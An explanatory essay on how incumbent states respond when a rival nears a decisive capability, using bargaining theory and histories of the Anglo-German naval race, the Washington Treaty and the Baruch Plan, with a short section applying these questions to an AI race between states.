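# How states respond when a rival nears a decisive capability, and what that suggests about AI

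## Why a rival's future strength can be a reason to act now

When a state believes a rival will soon have a weapon or technology that would upset the balance between them, it must decide what to do before that happens. Britain faced this decision over foreign battleships early in the twentieth century, the United States over the Soviet atomic bomb, and Israel over reactors in Iraq and Syria. Since 2022, American governments have faced it over Chinese artificial intelligence (AI).

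A decisive capability is a weapon or technology that would let its owner impose its will on rivals that lack it. The incumbent is the power whose position a rival's new capability would overturn, even if that power doesn't lead in the technology. In the 1980s, for example, Soviet leaders had a great deal to lose from American missile defences, although American engineers were ahead in that field.

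An incumbent has six broad responses, and governments often combine them:

- accept the new capability and rely on deterrence, usually on a second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack
- race, by building the same thing faster or in larger numbers
- deny the rival the materials, equipment or knowledge it needs
- sabotage the programme, meaning covert damage short of open attack
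- strike it openly
- bargain, by offering something in return for restraint, such as a security guarantee (a promise to defend the other state)

Politicians often confuse two kinds of open strike. A state strikes pre-emptively when the other side seems about to attack, and preventively when it wants to stop a threat that it expects to grow later. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, gives Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 as the model of pre-emption and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 as a case of prevention. International law accepts genuine pre-emption as self-defence but usually condemns prevention. Pre-emption is rare and fairly simple to explain, since whoever strikes first has better odds. Prevention is harder to explain because the attacker starts a war when nobody is about to attack it.

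### The commitment problem

War brings losses to both sides, so both have a reason to avoid it. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning it by force, and each would lose 10 from the fighting itself. Each expects 40 from war, while an even split would give each 50. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a settlement both sides prefer to war exists under very broad conditions, so an explanation of war has to identify what keeps them from reaching it. One side's decline is not a sufficient explanation. The rising state does not want a war while it is still weak, so the explanation must also show why it doesn't pay the incumbent to hold off.

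Part of Fearon's answer is that states keep military information secret. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate without revealing how it planned to fight.

The commitment problem can arise even when neither side has any secrets. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, and no court or police force can hold it to its word. A deal that both sides would prefer to war may therefore fail because both can see that the rising state will break it once it is stronger.

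In a simple example, controlling the thing in dispute is worth 100 in each of two periods, and the winner of a war controls it from then on. The incumbent would have a 70% chance of winning a war now, but that chance will fall to *p* once the rival has its new capability. Fighting a war in either period reduces the incumbent's total by 10.

If the incumbent fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130.

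If the incumbent waits, it gets at most 100 in the first period, and only if the rival concedes everything. In the second period the rival is strong and sets the terms. It will leave the incumbent just enough that fighting would gain it nothing, which is what the incumbent could expect from a war at that stage, 100*p* − 10. Waiting therefore brings at most 100 + (100*p* − 10). When *p* is below 0.4, this is less than the 130 the incumbent can expect from fighting now, so war is the better choice.

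If *p* = 0.1, waiting is worth 100 to the incumbent and war is worth 130. The rival expects 60 from a war now (30% of 200), minus its own costs, so a peace that gave the incumbent 135 and the rival 65 would leave both better off than war. But that peace would require the rival to hand over 35 in the second period, when the incumbent could no longer win anything by force. The rival would have no reason to do so, and the incumbent knows this in advance.

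These figures rest on Fearon's assumption that the rising state dictates the later terms. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that a rising state could credibly concede at most everything except what it could secure for itself by fighting. If the rival would also lose 10 by fighting, the most the incumbent can get in the second period rises from 100*p* − 10 to 100*p* + 10, and the incumbent does better by fighting now only when *p* is below 0.2. The motive for war is weaker, but it remains if the incumbent's position declines steeply enough.

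Powell's general result is that large, rapid shifts in power make bargaining break down. For states that care about the future almost as much as the present, he gives a condition for war: *D*(1 − *d*) > *d*, where *D* is the change in the chance of winning and *d* is the share of the prize that fighting destroys. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a sudden swing of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause it. Speed matters because the condition applies to each period separately. When the same swing takes decades, the shift in any one period can be too small to meet it, and the rising state can concede enough each time to keep the incumbent from fighting.

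In this account, the incumbent may have reason to act even if it expects no attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the rival is stronger. Fearon illustrates this with the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but an Iraq that controlled much of the Gulf's oil would have had great leverage over countries that depended on that oil.

Fearon also applies the argument to 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Austrian leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have promised restraint there, but the promise would have had little value, because Austria would have had to accept a more assertive Russian policy once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this problem made German leaders more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself, and he suspects that preventive motives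 usually work in combination with other causes. His claim is more modest than the historian A. J. P. Taylor's verdict, which he quotes, that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

### What weakens the motive, and what restores it

The example so far treats the shift as certain. Suppose instead that the rival's programme has only a 50% chance of success, and that success would cut *p* to 0.1. If the programme fails, the incumbent keeps its 70% chance, and its second period is worth 70 − 10 = 60. If it succeeds, the second period is worth 10 − 10 = 0. The average is 30, so waiting is worth 130 in total, the same as war now, and the incumbent gains nothing by attacking early. If the programme's chance of success is below 50%, waiting is better.

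Uncertainty does not always favour peace, though. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) observe that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to invest in arms, whereas earlier models had assumed outside causes such as economic growth. They show that if everyone could see those decisions, the threat of preventive war would deter the investment and peace would hold. But a state that can hide its programme may hope to keep it secret until the weapon is finished. Its adversary knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence that a programme exists. So although uncertainty about whether a known programme will succeed is a reason to wait, uncertainty about whether one exists can lead to an attack on a state that has none.

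Retaliation changes the calculation more. If the rival or one of its allies can hit back hard enough to raise the incumbent's wartime losses from 10 to 60, war now is worth 140 − 60 = 80. Waiting can bring at least 100, even if the incumbent gets nothing in the second period, so war is worse than waiting whatever the value of *p*.

That conclusion depends on an assumption the example has made throughout, that nobody can end up with less than nothing. This is reasonable for a quarrel over territory or trade, but a government that expects a dominant rival to destroy its state would value that outcome well below zero. Suppose it is worth −50, whether it follows from defeat now or submission later. War now is then worth 80 − 15 = 65, where 15 is a 30% chance of losing 50, and waiting is worth 100 − 50 = 50. The government again has a motive for war, despite the retaliation. The assumption that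 nobody can fall below zero may be the one that matters most when the capability in question could threaten a country's survival.

Fearon suggests that the rising state could solve this problem by giving up some of the sources of its new strength, as in the old European practice of letting other powers make compensating gains. That is harder when the states are bargaining over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it did not trust Stalin to stop there, and the result was a war that both sides had wanted to avoid. The declining state also has options short of war. In the model in *Hedging for Better Bets*, mild containment by the declining state gives a hostile rising state less reason to feign friendship. Cooperative behaviour then becomes better evidence of good intentions, good enough to dissuade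 the declining state from war even when the power shift is large. This result applies only when the declining state is unsure whether the two states' interests really conflict.

Living with the threat also costs money. Powell points out that most models include the cost of fighting but not the cost of arming. A state that would have to pay for deterrence every year, indefinitely, might prefer one attempt to remove the threat for good.

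### Where AI fits

Some governments and companies think two kinds of AI could be decisive: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which is far better than people at nearly all of them. Both depend on compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who gets hold of them can copy them like any file. An incumbent can withhold or bomb chips, but a stolen copy of the weights may be beyond its reach. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how a lead might grow quickly if AI helps to design better AI and better chips, setting off a cycle of improvement. Whether such a lead would be decisive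 is disputed, and Fearon doubts it in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

The commitment problem also applies to AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what the United States could promise its adversaries if it were about to gain overwhelming power through AI. Incentives and costs that look large today might look trivial to a much stronger country, and its leaders' aims might change as its power grew. They add that adversaries might act out of fear of such an advantage even if it is technically impossible. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also applies Fearon's argument and sees a significant risk of "pre-emptive war" before any state builds superintelligence, though by the usual definitions that war would be preventive.

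### Four questions for every case

*Striking First* boils the decision to attack down to two variables, the certainty of the threat and the advantage of striking first. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, have built a longer framework for AGI. The worked example points to four questions, which apply to battleships and bombs as well as to chips:

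1. How sure and how near did the threat look? In the example a 50% chance of failure was enough to remove the motive for war. What counts is the leaders' estimate at the time. Karl Mueller, who worked on *Striking First* and contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that beliefs about AGI will matter more for stability than its actual progress.
2. Could the programme be found and destroyed? The 70% in the example assumes that a war now would settle the matter. A strike that misses half the sites, or sets the rival back by a year, is worth far less.
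3. What could the rival do in return? This covers retaliation by its allies as well as its own forces, and political costs too. In October 1973 Israel chose not to attack Egypt first, in spite of the military advantage, because of what it would have cost abroad.
4. Could a promise be checked and kept? Inspectors may be able to establish that a state is honouring a deal today. The commitment problem is about whether it will still want to when it is stronger.

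## Britain and rival battle fleets, 1904 to 1936

Britain began the twentieth century with the largest navy in the world and relied on it to protect its empire and its food supply. Its leaders measured their safety by the "two-power standard", which meant having more modern battleships than the next two navies combined. Within twenty years, Germany and then the United States had set out to build fleets that threatened this lead. British ministers chose to outbuild the German fleet rather than attack it. They signed a treaty with the United States that gave up Britain's lead altogether.

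### Fisher's proposal

In 1807 the British government feared that Napoleon would take over the navy of neutral Denmark. A British force bombarded Copenhagen and carried off the Danish fleet, and Denmark then allied itself with France.

Admiral Sir John Fisher became First Sea Lord, the professional head of the Royal Navy, in October 1904. Within weeks he was talking of attacking the German fleet at Kiel. This would have been a preventive strike, since Germany was not about to attack. King Edward VII reportedly told Fisher he must be mad. In December the Earl of Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, told the prime minister that Fisher had meant it.

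In *Sir John Fisher and the policy of strategic deterrence, 1904-1908*, Dunley (2015) argues that Selborne was wrong. He found no sign that the Admiralty ever studied such an attack, or that Fisher seriously tried to persuade ministers. Fisher was also famously secretive, yet he told the story to a journalist he had only just met, presumably so that it would reach Berlin.

In *Memories*, however, Fisher (1919) describes urging the King in 1907 and 1908 to seize the German fleet, "probably without bloodshed". Germany had no dreadnoughts, the new type of battleship that Britain had introduced in 1906, and would have to deepen its harbours and the Kiel Canal before it could use any. But Fisher dictated this after the First World War, which he could then claim he would have prevented. He also wrote that Britain had seven dreadnoughts ready for battle in May 1907, whereas his letter to the King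 that year counted ships "built and building". Selborne's letter is better evidence that the proposal was serious, because he wrote it at the time. Still, the lack of any planning supports Dunley's view.

No minister took up Fisher's idea of attacking the German fleet at Kiel. In late 1904 the government was more worried about war with Russia, whose warships had just fired on British fishing boats, and perhaps with Russia's ally France. An attack on Kiel would have made an enemy of Germany as well. Fisher admitted that the Copenhagen precedent was not quite gentlemanly. The German threat was also several years off, and Britain could hope to meet it by building more ships, so it could wait without necessarily losing its lead.

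German leaders took talk of a British attack on their fleet more seriously than British leaders did. Journalists close to Fisher were openly calling for the fleet's destruction. On Christmas Eve 1904 the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, told the British ambassador that many Germans expected an attack. The Kaiser ordered his army and navy chiefs to plan for one, and the only plan they could produce was to seize neutral Denmark and hold the straits into the Baltic. He also tried to close the Baltic by allying with Russia. The tsar signed an agreement in July 1905, but the Russian government soon abandoned it to preserve its alliance with France. That summer Fisher and the King arranged for the Channel Fleet to cruise the Baltic, where it anchored inshore of the German fleet at Swinemünde.

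Dunley regards the policy as a success. In early 1906, during a crisis over Morocco, the Kaiser ordered his diplomats to accept the French demands because, he said, Germany's artillery and navy were not ready to fight. But fear also gave German leaders a reason to arm. In February 1905 a junior Admiralty minister boasted that the navy would strike before the enemy had read that war was declared. The Kaiser told the ambassador that he would probably have to enlarge the German fleet.

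### The race with Germany

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German building programme, wanted two capital ships (battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battle cruisers) for every three British ones, according to the historian Dirk Bönker's article *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. A fleet that size would have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and he hoped it would force Britain to accept Germany as an equal world power. In 1908 the Germans raised their building rate from three capital ships a year to four.

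That autumn the Admiralty learned that German yards had received contracts months ahead of the published timetable, which would have given Germany 13 dreadnoughts by spring 1912. The Admiralty now expected 17 and thought 21 possible, against 18 British ships. Newspapers and the opposition demanded eight new ships at once. The chancellor of the exchequer, David Lloyd George, called the reports "contractors' gossip", but the admirals on the Admiralty's board threatened to resign together. Reginald McKenna, who had been made navy minister to restrain spending, took their side. The government ordered four ships and kept the option of ordering four more. The Spectator (1909) reported that McKenna announced in July that the government would build those as well.

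Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* shows that the reports behind the scare were accurate, although historians have often assumed it had little basis. Tirpitz admitted in March 1909 that he had promised two contracts early, saying he did so to get a better price. The Admiralty wrongly assumed that ships begun early would be finished early. British officers who toured the German shipyards and the Krupp gun works correctly reported that both were excellent, but they missed how often the German navy's procurement rules delayed construction and how late monopoly suppliers delivered armour. German yards still took 36 to 40 months to build a large ship, and in spring 1912 Germany had ten dreadnoughts.

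Seligmann thinks Britain was prudent to assume the worst about Germany, since Tirpitz had been caught doing what he had always denied. Overestimating a rival is a tolerable mistake in an arms race. Britain paid for some battleships earlier than it needed to, but attacking Kiel based on the same estimate would have started a war.

In February 1912 the British government sent the war minister, Richard Haldane, to Berlin to look for a way to end the naval race. The Germans wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a future European war, and the British wanted a large cut in German shipbuilding. Neither side accepted the other's demand. A promise of neutrality would have required Britain to stand aside if Germany attacked France. Britain might then have faced a Germany that controlled the continent and no longer needed to keep its naval promises. Maurer (1997), in *Arms Control and the Anglo-German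 Naval Race before World War I*, argues that the talks failed because British leaders wanted to eliminate the German naval threat, while German leaders wanted a powerful battle fleet.

A month later Winston Churchill, by then navy minister, told the House of Commons how Britain would respond to whatever Germany built. In the speech, recorded in Hansard as *Navy Estimates, 1912-13*, he replaced the two-power standard with a commitment to keep a 60 percent lead over Germany in dreadnoughts, or 16 ships to 10. He explained that if 16 ships fought 10 and the two sides lost ships one for one, the stronger navy would have six left and the weaker none.

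If Germany kept to its existing law and laid down 12 ships over six years, Britain would lay down 21. For every ship Germany added, Britain would add two. If Germany cut back, so would Britain, and Churchill proposed that both countries build nothing in 1913. Germany would skip three ships and Britain five, which he thought was more than Germany could hope to sink even in a brilliant battle. The scheme needed no treaty, since each government could see what the other was building and respond.

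German leaders rejected this "naval holiday", and the International Churchill Society (2015) notes that Britain's own opposition leaders and foreign-policy officials disliked it too. Germany had gained some ground. Churchill told the Commons (Hansard, 1912) that Britain had 25 battleships less than ten years old in both 1902 and 1912, while Germany had gone from 11 to 18. But the British government had raised new taxes to pay for its ships. German politicians found that much harder, and many wanted the money for the army. When war came in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction and Germany had 26. According to 1914-1918-online, the naval race did not cause the decision for war, although it left the two countries hostile and suspicious.

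### Equality with the United States

In 1916 the American Congress approved 16 new battleships and battle cruisers, which would have given the United States a newer and more heavily armed battle fleet than Britain's. Japan also had a large programme. Britain came out of the First World War heavily in debt to the United States and could not win a building contest against a much richer country. American superiority was also easier for Britain to accept than German superiority would have been, because no British government expected the United States to blockade or invade Britain.

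The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by proposing that the main naval powers stop building capital ships and scrap many of those they had. Five countries signed the resulting treaty in February 1922. Britain and the United States accepted equal limits and Japan a lower one, in the ratio 5:5:3.

| Country | Capital ships kept in 1922 | Eventual limit, capital ships (tons) | Limit, aircraft carriers (tons) |
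|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

With a few exceptions, the signatories also agreed to start no new capital ships for ten years. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), lists the ships each country would scrap. The American list had 28, including 13 unfinished ships from the 1916 programme, two of which the navy could convert into aircraft carriers. Britain listed 24, including four it had not yet built and the original *Dreadnought*. Japan listed 16 and cancelled eight more planned ships.

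Britain, the United States and Japan also promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in most of their Pacific island possessions. The ban covered the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and Formosa (now Taiwan), but not Hawaii or Singapore.

Japanese admirals had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, the least they thought they needed to defend Japan. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams, and late in November they decrypted one from Tokyo telling the delegates they could settle for 60 percent, if they had to, in return for the freeze on Pacific bases. Hughes held out for 60 and got it. According to a U.S. Army history, the codebreakers produced nearly 5,000 messages, and knowing Japan's lowest figure gave the Americans a powerful position. The NSA rates the decrypts as "of mixed importance". Hughes barely changed his plan during the talks, so the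 telegrams probably made him firmer more than they influenced what he asked for.

### Why it held, and why Japan left

Limits on battleships were easy to check because the ships took years to build in a few large shipyards, and foreign naval attachés could watch the work. But *Great Britain and naval arms control*, a thesis on 1898 to 1914, points out that this was equally true during the Anglo-German race, so easy checking cannot explain why the talks of 1921 succeeded and those of 1912 failed.

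After the war, all the main powers had new reasons to save money, and Japan had more reason than most. According to *Washington Naval Treaty*, an online encyclopedia article, Japan had 55 percent of America's capital ships but only 18 percent of its national output. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Katō Tomosaburō, the head of the Japanese delegation, saw that a limit on his navy would also limit the American navy, which could otherwise grow far larger.

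This time the diplomats also dealt with each side's fears about how the others would use their ships. The United States, Britain, France and Japan agreed in a separate treaty to respect one another's Pacific islands. That treaty replaced Britain's alliance with Japan, which had worried the Americans. The freeze on bases reassured Japan, because an American fleet with no well-defended base west of Hawaii would struggle to fight in Japanese waters. Haldane had nothing comparable to offer when he went to Berlin.

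The Washington Treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could build, and the navies soon ordered cruisers of exactly that size. A conference at Geneva in 1927 broke down because Britain wanted many small cruisers to guard its trade routes, while the Americans wanted fewer, larger ones that could cross the Pacific. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936.

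The Japanese government had signed the London Naval Treaty of 1930 over the objections of its naval staff. That November a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died of his wounds the following year. Officers who had resented the 60 percent ratio since the Washington treaty of 1922 gained influence as the army and navy took more control of policy. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave that treaty. It then demanded full equality and, when refused, walked out of a new London conference in January 1936. A year later it was free of all limits. Britain, France and the United States signed a successor treaty without it.

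### Peace, or weakness?

Defenders of the Washington system point out that it stopped a battleship race for 14 years and spared Britain a contest that, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the country "simply could not afford". Critics reply that countries that kept to the limits fell behind the one preparing to break out of them. The freeze on bases made Japan the dominant military power in its region and left Hong Kong exposed. British shipyards and gun makers lost skilled workers during the long gap in orders. Japan's "big navy" officers complained, by contrast, that the treaty held Japan down.

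The critics are right about the military balance in the western Pacific. But their argument also requires that Britain and the United States would have built much more without a treaty, which is doubtful for the United States. Congress did not authorise a fleet of the size the treaties allowed until 1934. In 1939, more than two years after the ban on new Pacific bases had lapsed, the House of Representatives rejected funding to improve the harbour at Guam.

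## The United States and the Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1954

Britain had more warships than Germany, whereas after August 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. American leaders knew this monopoly would not last. They offered to give up the bomb under an international agreement but kept making bombs while they negotiated. Some generals, journalists and intellectuals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build its own bomb.

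### The Baruch Plan

Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped that the bomb would make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with. When it didn't, he turned to international control. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to the creation of a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and in January Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out what the United States should propose there. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, led the consultants who did most of the work. They finished *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* in March 1946.

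The consultants thought that inspection alone would fail, because a country could use the materials and plants of its civilian atomic industry to make bombs. They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the world's uranium and run every plant that could produce the explosive material. Inspectors would then not need to guess a government's intentions, because any such plant in national hands would be a violation. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that none would have a large head start if the system broke down.

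The consultants expected other countries to erode the American monopoly within five to twenty years in any case. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, also thought early in 1946 that the American lead would wane, and they wanted the United States to use that lead to shape the rules while it could. But they doubted that any rules would work. They wrote that no inspection system could be fully effective in a world of sovereign states, and that "ninety-nine percent effectiveness is no guarantee".

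President Harry Truman gave the job of presenting the American proposal to Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, recount that Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the consultants. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies and added a system of punishments. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the UN commission on 14 June, set out roughly this order of events:

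1. Governments would agree on a treaty and a charter for the Authority. Until then the United States would disclose only what others needed to understand its proposals.
2. The Authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them. Its staff would have free access to each country.
3. The Authority would take over the dangerous plants in stages, and the United States would hand over control of its own activities as each stage required.
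4. Once the whole system was working and the punishments were in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share the remaining know-how.

Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. Under the UN Charter, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could each veto a punishment in the Security Council. Baruch insisted that no country should have a veto in atomic matters, because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might produce a bomb within a year.

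Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a proposal that reversed the sequence. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would oversee the agreement. Both would be under the Security Council, where the veto would remain.

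In December 1946 the commission voted for the American plan by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote was effectively a defeat, because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which could also block it in the Security Council.

### Why the bargain failed

The simplest explanation is that neither side would disarm first. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, argued in 1946 that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to reveal both at the start, while the United States kept its bombs, plants and bombers until the end. Truman dismissed Wallace that September, after Wallace had publicly attacked American policy.

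The Americans had planned for this advantage. In November 1945, before there was a plan to negotiate over, Vannevar Bush, the government's chief wartime scientist, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, assumed in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development* that the United States would go on producing bomb material during the talks. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants assured readers that the United States would be "in a favorable position" if the system broke down halfway. In October 1946 the physicist Richard Tolman studied whether to stop making bombs at once. According to *Tolman on the Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture* (2012), he warned that publicly halting production and then deciding to resume would damage international relations.

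The order of steps Gromyko proposed had the same fault in reverse, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not secretly building some. Both sides faced a commitment problem, because Stalin could not rely on an American promise to disarm after inspectors had found all his plants, and Truman could not rely on a Soviet promise not to build bombs.

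Inspection was at least as large an obstacle. Stalin opposed letting foreign missions work inside the Soviet Union, both because openness might weaken his regime and because a survey thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have given their bombers a list of targets. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have told the United States enough without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. The Joint Chiefs also objected that foreign inspectors in American factories would violate patent rights and commercial secrecy, and they doubted that any great power would trust reports by inspectors of another nationality.

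The third explanation is that Stalin would have built a bomb whatever the Americans offered. He had ordered an all-out effort in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable.

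Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which mattered least. If a country broke the treaty and started building bombs, the others could go to war with it even if a veto blocked the Security Council from acting. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann all criticised his fixation on the veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough reasons for the talks to fail, and that clearer American policy would probably not have saved them. Stalin's early decision makes this likely, although he never received an offer that would have protected him during the transition. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which Oppenheimer once directed, traces some of today's nuclear safeguards to the plan.

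### The case for attacking first

Groves had little faith in international control. The State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy* includes a memorandum he wrote in January 1946 on how atomic weapons would change the army. In it he argued that a truly hard-headed United States would not let any country outside its firm alliances have such weapons, and that if one began to make them, the United States would destroy its ability to do so before it became a threat. But he expected the Soviet Union to need twenty years to build a bomb, according to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information. He lost control of the bomb programme to a civilian commission in 1947 and left the army the next year.

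Other senior officers, including the air force generals Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Outside government, the military writer George Eliot wanted the United States to warn Moscow that it would bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

The best-known supporter of preventive war was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was neither a hawk nor an admirer of American power. He thought that if the Soviet Union got the bomb, a war between two atomic powers would eventually follow and be far worse than either world war. He wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly to force the Soviet Union into a system of international control, threatening war if it refused. A listener at one of his speeches remembered him going further and calling for an American nuclear attack while there was still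 time. Russell later denied having supported preventive war, then admitted it on the BBC in 1959, when he was president of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament.

Gentile finds in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945-1950* that the idea of preventive war was widespread among American military leaders. They were often cryptic about it because it conflicted with the American ideal of never striking first.

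### What a strike could have done

The United States had the world's only atomic arsenal, but for most of the monopoly it was tiny. Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen give these totals in *Global Nuclear Weapons Inventories, 1945–2010* (2010):

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
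| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |

Even these figures overstate what the air force could have used in the early years. A team of about forty people needed two days to assemble one of the first bombs, and only about thirty aircraft could carry the bombs. Without bases in Britain or elsewhere abroad, the bombers could not reach most Soviet targets and return. In January 1949 LeMay, who had just taken over the bomber force, tested his crews with a simulated night raid on Dayton, Ohio. By his account, not one aircraft completed the mission as planned.

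The planners also didn't know where to aim. The Soviet atomic plants were scattered across a closed country, and the main plutonium works was in the Urals, far from any border. Zaidi and Dafoe report that American planners had immense difficulty choosing targets of any kind. The U-2 spy plane, which later photographed many Soviet installations, did not fly over the country until 1956. An attack on the Soviet atomic programme in 1947 or 1948 would therefore have started a war without much chance of ending the programme.

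The United States also could not expect to win that war quickly. In May 1949, a committee of officers reported to the Joint Chiefs on a planned attack with 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The attack would have cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent and killed as many as 2.7 million people. But the officers did not expect it to make the Soviet government surrender, or to stop the Red Army from advancing quickly into western Europe and the Middle East.

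The Soviet army had shrunk from about 500 divisions at the end of the Second World War to 175. Matthew Evangelista's *Stalin's Postwar Army Reappraised* (1982) showed that many of these were well below full strength, but American planners mostly assumed they were not. The western countries had about 375,000 occupation troops in Germany and Austria and another 400,000 soldiers elsewhere in western Europe, not counting Britain. American war plans assumed that the Soviet Union would overrun most of the continent, and that winning it back might take a year or more. Stalin could therefore deter the United States without an atomic bomb, because he could retaliate against countries the Americans wanted to protect.

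The monopoly did not give the United States much leverage in smaller disputes either. In June 1948 Soviet forces cut off the land routes to West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted almost another year, until an airlift made it pointless.

### The test that came four years early

In July 1949 the CIA put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August. On 3 September an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust from the explosion. The CIA, apparently unaware of the finding, repeated its mid-1953 estimate in a memorandum dated 20 September. Truman announced the Soviet test three days later.

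The Americans could have predicted the Soviet bomb more accurately. Bush and the chemist James Conant had warned in September 1944 that other countries might catch up within four years, which was about a year too early. The Joint Chiefs were much further off in early 1946, when they estimated that a great power starting from scratch would need five to seven years with equipment from industrial countries, and fifteen to twenty without it.

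Groves and others overestimated how much a shortage of uranium would slow the Soviet Union. They believed that it had only poor ore and could not quickly learn to process it, and the United States had been quietly buying up the world's rich deposits in an early attempt to deny them to the Soviets. But the Soviet Union had seized uranium in Germany at the end of the war, and it then mined large amounts in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. It had also received a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, and its first bomb was nearly a copy.

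Contempt also played a part. Groves told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* in 1948 that comparing Soviet industry with American industry was like comparing an oxcart with an automobile. People in Washington joked that the Russians could not smuggle in an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. Many officials were so sure of the American lead that they opposed spending money on a system to detect Soviet tests.

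The United States underestimated Soviet progress, whereas the British Admiralty had overestimated Germany's in 1909. This made both a strike and a serious offer seem less urgent. The government had little solid evidence of how far the Soviet programme had come, and Zaidi and Dafoe think such evidence might have made war more likely.

### NSC-68 and the debate of 1950

The Soviet test made preventive war more acceptable to discuss. In February 1950 *Newsweek* reported that some members of Congress were speculating about it, though it had been "an almost forbidden subject". That month Paul Nitze, the head of policy planning at the State Department, began a review of American strategy. His small team worked until April on the resulting paper, NSC-68, according to *America's Cold Warrior*.

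Nitze's team estimated that the Soviet Union would have about 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, and thought it could then badly damage the United States in a surprise attack. Because they expected the American position to decline so steeply, the team considered war as one of four possible policies. They rejected war first on military grounds. They did not expect an atomic attack to make the Soviet Union give in, and they thought the Soviet army would still be able to dominate most or all of Europe and Asia. They added that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, that responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive", and that even victory would not settle the ideological conflict.

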